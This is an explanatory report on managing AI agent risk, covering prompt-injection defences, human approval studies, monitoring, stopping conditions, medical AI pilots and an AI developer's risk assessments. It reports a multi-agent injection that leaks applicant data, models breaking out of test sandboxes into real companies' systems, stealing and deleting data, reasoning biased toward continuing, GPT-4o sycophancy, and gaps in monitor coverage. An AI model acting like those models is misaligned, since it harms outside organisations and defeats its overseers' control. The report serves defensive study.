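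With CaMeL in each agent, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successes occurred where one agent passed work to another. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents treated the database text as data, but the coordinating agent pasted a summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL, a modified version that sends instructions and data through separate channels, reduced successful attacks to zero. GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of the AgentDojo tasks with multi-CaMeL.

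GPT-5.5 completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks with CaMeL, and no attack in the test succeeded even without it, so a company using the model might question whether CaMeL is worthwhile. Peters-Gill and colleagues respond that the attacks may have been too weak, since some attacks in a large public competition worked on every leading model tested. The case for CaMeL therefore rests on attacks that nobody has tried yet. That is a good reason to use it where one failure could be ruinous, but a weak reason for low-stakes work such as sorting newsletters.

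CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences because it has to generate longer programs, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes finer checks on each use of a tool. *CaMeLoT* checks plans before they run using temporal logic, which states rules about the order of events. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a screen. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) surveys two alternatives: Progent, which enforces fixed least-privilege rules on tool use, and Task Shield, which checks whether each action serves the user's goal. Task Shield's developers reported that agents using it completed 69.79% of tasks on AgentDojo and that 2.07% of attacks succeeded. These results can't be compared with the CaMeL figures, which come from newer models and a modified test.

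Two leading coding products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both offer fixed permission rules, a sandbox and automated review of actions, according to Yan. A sandbox alone does not strictly separate instructions from data, so a deployer who wants that separation should ask the vendor whether the product provides it.

### Why filters can't carry the load alone

Many vendors sell filters that try to recognise attacks in incoming text. Willison distrusts products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting past such a filter within 14 tries. An attack that gets through must still fool the model behind the filter. But the filter usually relies on a model too, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues classify filters as defences that make attacks harder without guaranteeing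 protection.

Filters also stop legitimate work. If one wrongly flagged 1% of the mail company's 200,000 letters a year, staff would have 2,000 extra letters to check. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce that number but let more attacks through.

Other filters, such as the classifier in Claude Code's Auto Mode, examine the action an agent is about to take. These can also catch alignment flaws, because a harmful action may look the same whether an outsider or the model itself prompted it. Apollo Research attacked Auto Mode for two weeks, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo had kept some of its attacks secret, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the classifier to known attacks. But a new attack aimed at the product can succeed far more often, as wunderwuzzi's did.

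Filters make failures rarer but don't cap the loss from any one of them, so the mail company still needs its limits on recipients and on messages per hour.

### Why people approve what they should stop

A company could have an employee approve every letter. The mail agent handles about 800 letters per working day, so at 30 seconds each, the reviews would take nearly seven hours. If the agent goes badly wrong in one task out of 20,000, the reviewer would see a dangerous letter about once every five weeks.

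People are bad at reviewing permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, told them that it was evaluating them but not on what, and at one point replaced a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

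Anthropic published these results to justify making Auto Mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so part of the decline may reflect differences between testers. Even with generous allowance for these caveats, 13.6% is a very low score.

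Using both checks would barely have helped. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that Auto Mode missed, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. They would have caught about 16 if the two checks' errors had been independent.

Yan found a higher catch rate under easier conditions. In an online study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

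| Method | Approval requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model refers doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the users, and they still approved 46% of them. Standing rules did worst, largely because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Some approvals were probably sensible, since an unrequested action can be welcome. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The study is therefore better evidence of how well people hold an agent to its instructions than of how well they spot danger.

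The two studies also differ in how often something was wrong. Yan's participants met an unrequested action in more than a third of cases, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws on inspection research showing that people are especially likely to miss rare targets, and argues that checking very accurate output can therefore take more effort. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) adds that people may stop checking because it is sensible to copy an assistant's answers if they have always found it right. People who have seen an automated aid make a mistake check it more. A mail agent that made fewer mistakes would therefore give its reviewer less practice at finding them and less reason to look.

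Even an alert reviewer may lack the necessary information. Suppose the agent asks on Monday to change a customer's postal address, and on Tuesday to post a replacement bank card. Each request looks reasonable, but together they could send the card to a thief. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this problem, noting that the information a person needs may lie outside the action on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect.

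Giving reviewers a better display may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface for finding an agent's errors. It made people more confident in their decisions but not meaningfully more accurate, which is a problem for a company that relies on their approval.

Users who approve fewer steps can still monitor an agent closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Interrupting helps more with a long coding task, which a person can watch as it runs, than with sending an email, which takes a second.

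The mail company would do better to ask for approval rarely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending more actions for review can make the outcome less safe. Suppose fixed rules, such as holding any letter with an attachment, send ten letters a day to a reviewer, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer has time to catch 60% of the dangerous letters in that group, 48% of all dangerous letters would be stopped. A reviewer who had to review all 800 letters, and caught the same share of dangerous ones as Anthropic's testers did, would stop about 14%.

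Reviewers may also do better with whole plans than with single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends reviewing plans, and describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change a step's details before it runs.

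*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, choosing reviewers who can judge the output, and excluding anyone who benefits from an approval. In the mail company, the last condition excludes the customer service staff whose backlog the agent is clearing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that telling reviewers to be more careful does little when checking takes far more effort than clicking "approve". Showing the recipient, the attachment and the customer's original request side by side would at least make checking quicker.

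The company estimates that its existing safeguards contain 95% of failures. If that estimate depends on an employee approving every letter, it is almost certainly too high. The company should test the reviewer as it tests the agent, by slipping harmless copies of dangerous letters into the queue and counting how many the reviewer approves.

### The controls compared

| Control | Flaw it limits | Cost in usefulness | Typical failure |
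| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least privilege | Security and alignment | Tasks stall when the agent lacks a permission | Staff widen permissions to finish a task |
| Separate account | Security and alignment | One more account to manage, with less access than an employee's | The account collects rights that nobody removes |
| Isolated environment | Security and alignment | Each new tool needs configuring | Someone opens a gap for a task that needs the network |
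| Blocked outbound traffic | Mainly security, but also accidental leaks | No free browsing or mail to new addresses | Data leaves through a permitted channel |
| Reversible actions and backups | Security and alignment | Storage and short delays | Data has already leaked, or the agent can reach the backup |
| Rule of Two | Security | One of the agent's main jobs, or staff time for supervision | A "trusted" sender or recipient turns out to be hostile |
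| Fixed plans and labelled data, as in CaMeL | Security | 6–24% of completed tasks in tests of two strong models, and slower work | False data enters a correct plan, or text passes between agents as an instruction |
| Filters on incoming text | Security | False alarms | An attacker finds wording that the filter misses |
| Filters on actions | Security and alignment | Some legitimate actions blocked | A harmful action looks routine |
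| Human approval | Security and alignment | Staff time and slower replies | The reviewer approves out of habit or sees too little to judge |

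## Watching the system and deciding when to stop using it

Ruth Adeyemi signed based on three estimates: ten failures a year, 99.5% of them contained, and a severe loss of $3m. Once the agent starts work, the company can check these estimates against events if somebody looks for the right events and can stop the agent in time.

### What to watch

The company needs more than the agent's own summaries to know what the agent did. It should keep independent logs from the mail server and the customer database, showing which letters were sent, which files were opened and which records were changed. The gym assistant could have truthfully reported a successful booking, and the rest of what it did would have appeared only in the gym's own records.

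Staff should also look for near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. Suppose the agent sends a medical letter to the wrong address, and the letter bounces because the mailbox is full. Nobody complains, so the month's record shows no problem, although every safeguard failed. The company should count near misses separately from contained failures, in which a safeguard stops the bad letter, because a contained failure is some evidence that the safeguard works and a near miss is evidence that it doesn't.

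People often start using an agent beyond its approved purpose because it is good at its job. For example, someone in the personnel department likes its summaries and asks it to sort job applications. Adeyemi never accepted the risk of that use. A monthly comparison of the agent's tasks and tools with her record would catch the change, but only if the company knows which agents it has. The research firm Gartner predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, according to ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about*. Even if that forecast is far too high, a company can lose track of a few dozen agents that departments set up for themselves.

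The supplier may also change the model without changing the product's name. The 60,000 clean runs in Adeyemi's record would then come from a model the company no longer uses. The company should ask for notice of such changes, stay on the old version as long as the supplier allows, and replay the same messages through the new one.

### Logs and monitors that can block an action

Staff who read the logs on Friday may learn how Monday's leak happened, but only after the letter has been sent. A monitor between the agent and the mail server can hold the letter back. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) treats blocking an action before it does harm and understanding an incident afterwards as separate parts of oversight. The company needs both. A blocking monitor usually has seconds to judge one action, while a person with a week of logs can connect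 requests that look harmless individually, such as the change of address and the replacement bank card.

The severe case in the mail company's record assumes that someone stops the agent within an hour. The agent can send at most 20 letters an hour, so the severe case is 20 confidential letters at $150,000 each, or $3m. If an attack starts at 5 p.m. and staff read the logs at 9 the next morning, the agent could send 320 letters. At the same cost per letter, the loss would be $48m, nearly ten times what Adeyemi may commit. A fixed rule that shuts the agent down after 20 letters in one night would bring the severe case back to $3m, even with nobody on duty.

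A blocking monitor is often another AI model that reviews the agent's actions and any reasoning it writes down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening. A decision that relies on monitoring therefore depends on a catch rate that may fall with the next model. The mail company assumed that its second check misses 10% of the failures that reach it. If a new model raised that to 50%, the share of failures that go uncontained would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, and the chance of at least one uncontained failure in a year would rise from 5% to 22%.

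The number of alarms would not reveal the problem, because a monitor that misses more failures raises fewer alarms. The company can measure the catch rate by planting letters, say 100 a month, like those it uses to test its human reviewer. A monitor with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 16 or more of them only about 4% of the time, so it would be sensible to stop trusting the monitor at 16 misses. The hourly cap and the list of permitted recipients keep working whatever the monitor misses, and the case for keeping the agent is weak if it holds only when the monitor works.

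### Setting stopping conditions in advance

Adeyemi's record lists events that reopen the decision, but a review can take weeks, and the agent would keep running in the meantime. The company can attach an immediate action to each event. It can restrict the agent to writing drafts, pause it while clerks take over, or withdraw it.

| Event | Action on the same day | What has to happen before the agent resumes |
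| --- | --- | --- |
| One near miss | Restrict to drafts | Staff find the cause and fix it |
| The monitor misses 16 of 100 planted letters | Restrict to drafts | The monitor passes a new test |
| The supplier changes the model | Restrict to drafts | The new model passes the trial |
| Someone publishes an attack that works on this product | Restrict to drafts, or pause if drafts could also do harm | The attack fails in the company's own test |
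| Two near misses in a month | Pause | A new trial and a new signature from Adeyemi |
| One uncontained failure | Pause | The same, after the company has told and compensated the customers affected |
| A second uncontained failure within a year | Withdraw | Somebody makes the case for an agent again from the beginning |

The limits on near misses, which look strict, follow from the company's own estimates. If those estimates are right, there is about a 5% chance that any failure gets past the safeguards in the first year, whether or not luck then prevents harm. If internal audit is right to doubt the second check, the chance is 39%. If Adeyemi had initially given the auditors a one in four chance of being right, a single near miss in the first year should raise her estimate to nearly three in four.

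Strict conditions have a serious drawback because staff may hide near misses if reporting one means losing a tool they like. Utah's regulators face a similar problem with medical AI systems that have to pass difficult cases to a doctor. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must treat such a handover as the tool working correctly, and the state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing from fewer handovers. The mail company could copy this by praising reports, keeping the first response mild, and collecting bounced letters automatically so that it does not depend on anyone's honesty.

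Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent, but only Adeyemi should be able to restart it. A needless pause costs about $9,600 a day in lost benefit, whereas if the agent leaks letters for an hour while an employee looks for permission to stop it, the company could lose $3m.

### Loosening oversight in stages

An organisation can also set conditions that the agent must meet before it gets more freedom. In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state's AI office can suspend a state rule for one company and one use, for up to 12 months at first.

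ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The system can select only preapproved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne.

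Two earlier pilots let AI systems renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. Doctronic's pilot covers nearly 200 common drugs, and the Utah office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out its stages. Legion Health's pilot covers only psychiatric drugs, and the office published the agreement rates that pilot has to reach.

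| Pilot | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews after issue | Later checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Stage of 500 patients, daily | Weekly sample |
| Doctronic, general renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |

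The office's general description of its pilots is stricter in some ways. Under it, two physicians must approve each prescription at the start, and the system can issue its own only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a case or hands it to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant. But the later reviews are weekly and then monthly, less frequent than the schedule reported for Nolla, so anyone judging the pilot should check the signed agreement.

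Under all these versions, companies must show results before they can take each step. The office writes that missing a benchmark "stops the advance" rather than extending the timetable. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses the autonomous stage and returns every prescription to a physician. The mail company's conditions should work the same way, because an agent that regains a lost freedom after a fixed two weeks has not shown that the cause of its failure is gone.

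The benchmarks are weaker evidence than they seem. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, so a system slightly worse than the one it advertises could pass a 95% threshold. Legion could disagree with physicians four times in 250 requests and still pass, so its true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.6%. Physicians also disagree with one another, often harmlessly, so the severity of the disagreements matters more than their number. Doctronic rates each disagreement for medical risk. In roughly the first three months, it reported none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page on the pilot.

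Checking a random sample also finds rare dangers slowly. A physician who reviews 10% of prescriptions will, on average, first see a dangerous one when the system has issued ten of them. At 5%, it will have issued 20. This delay may be tolerable for acne cream but not for a drug that can stop the heart. Utah has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from Doctronic's list.

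The state also changed how Doctronic advances to the next stage. Originally, the whole list of drugs could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. Now each group of medications needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval. The mail company could similarly let its agent send appointment confirmations after a trial of them without problems, while clerks continue to approve replies to complaints.

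In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. State officials refused because a physician still reviewed every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They added that the company reports monthly and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

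By then, outside testers had found potential weaknesses when someone deliberately misused the system. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and it still required a practitioner to authorise every request. Continuing on those terms was defensible, though people who approve long runs of correct requests tend to miss the bad one. The same argument cannot justify the later stages, where prescriptions go out before a physician sees them. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later. Until it has those results, it cannot say that the remaining risk is worth taking, even though the pilot has done little visible harm.

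Utah's permission may not be enough either. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. A deployer with one regulator's permission should still be ready for another authority to stop the system.

### What makes stopping possible

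Stopping conditions only work if the company can get by without the agent. If the agent's $15 benefit per task comes from saving clerks' time at $30 an hour, each task saves half an hour, and a day's 800 tasks save 400 hours, the work of 50 clerks. If the company has dismissed all 50, its managers will find reasons to keep a failing agent running.

The company does not need to keep all 50 clerks. If one letter in ten is urgent, five clerks could answer those during a pause while the rest of the mail waits. To stay in practice, the five could handle a tenth of the ordinary mail all year. This would cost the company about $240,000 in lost benefit, but the restricted agent would still be worth about $2m a year. The company should also test this arrangement by switching the agent off for a day each quarter. It might find that the clerks no longer have passwords for the order system, or that nobody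 has updated their instructions since the agent arrived.

Nolla and Doctronic need a fallback too. Returning every prescription to a physician is easy with 100 patients. But if a service issued 1,000 prescriptions a day and each review took two minutes, it would have to find more than 33 hours of physicians' time a day at short notice. A company that relaxes its oversight as it grows should either stay small enough that physicians could still review every prescription or be prepared to turn patients away.

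The contract can make leaving cheap or very expensive. The mail company should ask for a right to cancel without penalty if a serious new flaw comes to light, a copy of its data in a form that other software can read, and no minimum spend during a pause. Utah's draft agreement with Doctronic lets either side end it at any time and for any reason. A similar clause would let the mail company leave easily, but it would let the supplier leave too. Even a deployer that never wants to stop using the system needs a fallback, because the supplier may withdraw the model.

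### Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI has used both kinds of withdrawal on the same model. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published an account that May of how the flaw had got through. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway, which it later described as the wrong decision. Counting complaints would be a poor safeguard against such a flaw, since many people enjoy flattery. A deployer could add a stopping condition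 that delays the release if a tester feels uneasy about the model but can't explain why, until somebody has looked into it.

Retiring GPT-4o altogether was much harder. When GPT-5 replaced it in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within about a day. Some had built their working habits around the model, and others had come to treat it as a companion. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, but critics found the version these users wanted back too eager to please as well. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that is still many people in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

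In April, OpenAI rolled back the update quickly because it had a working predecessor to return to and users had spent only days with the new version. By August, people had relied on GPT-4o for more than a year. They resisted its withdrawal partly because it had real value to them, so OpenAI could not fairly dismiss their resistance as stubbornness. But stopping also gets harder the longer an organisation waits, which favours acting on the first clear sign of a flaw. A partial pause can be easier to bear than a withdrawal, and Anthropic paused parts of its own work in 2026.

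### How often companies roll back agents

Companies apparently stop using AI agents quite often. Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% said their organisation had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the trigger was the inability to work out what had gone wrong.

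Sinch found that 98% of these companies were increasing their AI investment in 2026 and that 62% had agents in production. If the rollback and production figures describe the same group of companies, at least 36% had rolled back one agent and were running another.

Organisations with the most mature governance had a higher rollback rate, at 81%. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, attributed this to better monitoring, which lets them see failures sooner. That is plausible, but these organisations may also have more agents. If each agent had a 25% chance of a rollback, a company with five agents would have a 76% chance of at least one and a company with six would have an 82% chance, so one extra agent could explain the gap.

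Sinch has an interest in these results because it sells communications infrastructure, and the survey identified satisfaction with that infrastructure as the strongest predictor of success. BriefGlance's *74% of Enterprises Roll Back AI Customer Agents Due to Governance Failures* adds that 86% of the companies were considering new communications providers. Its headline attributes every rollback to governance failures, which the list of triggers does not support. Anushree Verma, an analyst at Gartner, told ITPro that AI projects fail because of a combination of unclear business value, rising costs and inadequate risk controls. Some of the rollbacks in Sinch's figure may therefore have had little to do with safety, and the survey cannot show how many companies stopped an agent because a condition they had set in advance was met.

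## An AI developer that relies on its own flawed models

Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its staff use them to write software, generate training data and carry out research. The company therefore faces the same decision about its own models that the mail company faces about its agent. It knows more about their flaws than any customer does, but it also has more reason to play them down, because it sells the models and uses them to build their successors. Most of the evidence about its decisions in 2026 comes from Anthropic itself, though much of that evidence is too unflattering to be promotional.

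### How the rating rose

In February, Anthropic published the first of the risk reports it expects to issue every three to six months. The reports cover only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. One of these risks arises when a powerful organisation relies heavily on AI. For example, a model that writes much of an AI developer's code could distort the results of safety research, or plant a weakness for a later model to exploit. Anthropic, whose most capable model was then Claude Opus 4.6, rated this risk "very low but not negligible".

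Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable than Anthropic's earlier models, and Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. A day is long enough to run automated tests but not to learn how a model behaves over weeks of real work, so the first internal users were in effect still testing it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) reports that the company's staff relied heavily on Mythos Preview for coding and data generation, often as an autonomous agent. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried Anthropic, so the company could not rule those actions out because of limited permissions. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", although it considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model. It said it would have to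 speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

The February report said such harm would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, as senior employees do. The April update describes the same situation but says only that the likelihood would be "higher". Anthropic could defend the milder wording, because both documents add that the likelihood also depends on the model's behaviour and on how closely people monitor it. But Anthropic should still explain to its readers why it softened the warning while moving closer to that situation.

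Outsiders can't see how a company uses its models internally unless the company reports it. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic reported late. The company's policy at the time seemed to require it to publish, within 30 days of some internal deployments, a discussion of how the new model affected its earlier risk analysis. The post calls this a potential discrepancy, and whether Anthropic missed the deadline depends on which internal uses the policy was meant to cover.

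| Document (2026) | Most capable model covered | Rating of misalignment risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February risk report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April risk update | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June system card | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August risk report | Model 2 (unreleased) | Low |
| September system card | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

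The summary of the June card first gave the risk as "low", which Anthropic corrected to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the document. Seven weeks later, the company deliberately adopted "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that these words have no strict definition, so nobody can convert the change into a probability.

### Four break-ins that went unnoticed

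On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By Friday it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. It began notifying the affected organisations on Monday and published its account on 30 July.

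In each case, Anthropic gave a model a staged hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake. The model then broke into the systems of real organisations. The fourth case, discovered in August, had happened in January.

| Model | Outcome | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems | Attacked after it had been unable to abort the task |
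| Opus 4.7 | Attacked one company in four runs, took user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Released malware that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into another company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

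The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed, which is close to the invented mail agent's rate of one in 20,000. But these runs were much longer than the mail agent's replies. Each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic, so anyone watching live would have had time to intervene. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions either.

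In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation, and that the newest of them had stopped when it learned otherwise. This made the company cautiously optimistic.

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of that account. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous, and only then did it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking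 in most reruns.

Anthropic also admitted that it had relied on Claude's statements to make overly strong claims about Claude's beliefs. A deployer who relied on the July account would have concluded that sealing the test environment solved the problem, but six weeks later Anthropic also described two forms of misalignment. Early incident reports are useful, but decisions based on them should be easy to revisit.

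### Why Anthropic expects little catastrophic harm

The August risk report appeared between these two accounts. By then Anthropic also relied on a more capable model that it calls Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release the model and was not slowing development broadly.

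According to Mowshowitz's review, on a test built from technical problems that Anthropic had already solved, Model 2 found the root cause 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Keeping Model 2 in-house prevents outsiders from misusing it but does not reduce the risk of heavy use inside a powerful organisation. Anthropic reviewed the model first and limited its early use to places with better controls, but the review was short and its evidence came mostly or entirely from earlier versions.

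To estimate the risk from misalignment, Anthropic starts from a formula much like the mail company's:

catastrophic risk = sum over kinds of misalignment (probability × harm if it occurs × share of harm not mitigated)

There are three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is a tendency that the company has reason to think exists, usually because it has seen examples. Unknown pervasive misalignment would show in so many situations that training or testing should reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The two unknown kinds count only if they are severe, meaning they could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe. For example, a model could sabotage safety research, poison a later model's training data, or copy itself out of the company.

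| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Share of harm not mitigated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Already observed, but low expected harm | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist; no rating for the harm if it does | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Low |

The known kind of misbehaviour certainly occurs, so it adds little risk only if it does little harm. Anthropic gives three reasons to think the harm is small. The misbehaviour it has seen was worrying but not catastrophic. The models were trying to finish a task that someone had given them, and a model with no aim beyond its task has little reason to sabotage research or escape. The company has also seen no sign that the models misbehave in secret. This evidence had two gaps when the report came out. Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect, and Anthropic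 had not yet read the transcripts of the UK AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations.

A "low" rating in a risk report means that a catastrophe is unlikely, not that incidents are rare. By that standard, the conclusion fits what happened in July. The break-ins harmed several organisations but did not come close to destabilising the world. The security company whose database Mythos 5 entered would rate the harm differently, and so would a deployer whose worst case is a leaked archive.

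Anthropic also expects its safeguards to stop most of the harm. A model would probably have to attempt something harmful many times, many of the attempts would happen in monitored settings, and staff would intervene after catching one. How well this works depends on how much activity is monitored. According to Mowshowitz, one monitor covers every extended-reasoning response that the most common agents give to most internal users. For some other traffic in which models use tools, only 0.2% is sampled.

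Suppose a model makes 20 harmful attempts and the monitors flag every harmful attempt they read. With full coverage, they will catch the model. With 0.2% coverage, the chance of catching at least one attempt is 1 − 0.998^20, or about 4%. The argument is therefore strong for the agents that most staff use and weak for unusual ones. It is also weak where a single success would be irreversible, a case that Anthropic argues separately.

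All of these estimates depend on the claim that models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. If that is false, a clean record is much weaker evidence, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail too. Anthropic had also weakened the evidence for this claim by mistakenly letting the scoring of some training tasks take the model's written reasoning into account. That reasoning helps monitors only if training has not taught the model to make it look good. Anthropic estimates that the mistake affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, and believes that it made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring.

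Finally, Anthropic addresses risks that the formula leaves out. It argues that its eight routes are enough to represent the danger, and that nobody is likely to deliberately build a misaligned model, because this would be hard to hide and few people would want the result.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic wrote that these arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it chose "low". It explained in a later system card that the recent incidents had increased its uncertainty. The higher rating was sensible because the incidents affect more than one term of the formula. They showed that known flaws could do more harm than Anthropic had seen before, and that its monitoring could miss them for months.

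### Benefits, and the difference one company makes

A low risk still needs a benefit to justify it. In February, Anthropic argued that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because being a leading developer lets it do things that smaller or less careful companies could not. It said it could choose especially beneficial uses of AI, show that safety practices are affordable, and tell the public what the most capable models do. Mowshowitz lists the examples added in the August report: Anthropic had delayed the release of Mythos Preview, refused to relax its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, supported some safety laws, and published details of its own failures.

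The August report also acknowledges downsides. Other developers train on the outputs of Anthropic's models, use Claude to build their own, and learn from its research. The company's success attracts investment and shows rivals what is possible. This speeds the arrival of powerful systems that society may not be ready for. Whether the benefits outweigh these downsides depends mainly on what would happen if Anthropic stopped, which nobody can test. The world might be worse off if less careful companies took its place, but better off if the whole field slowed down.

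This is why Anthropic reports risk in two ways. Marginal risk is the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the level of risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

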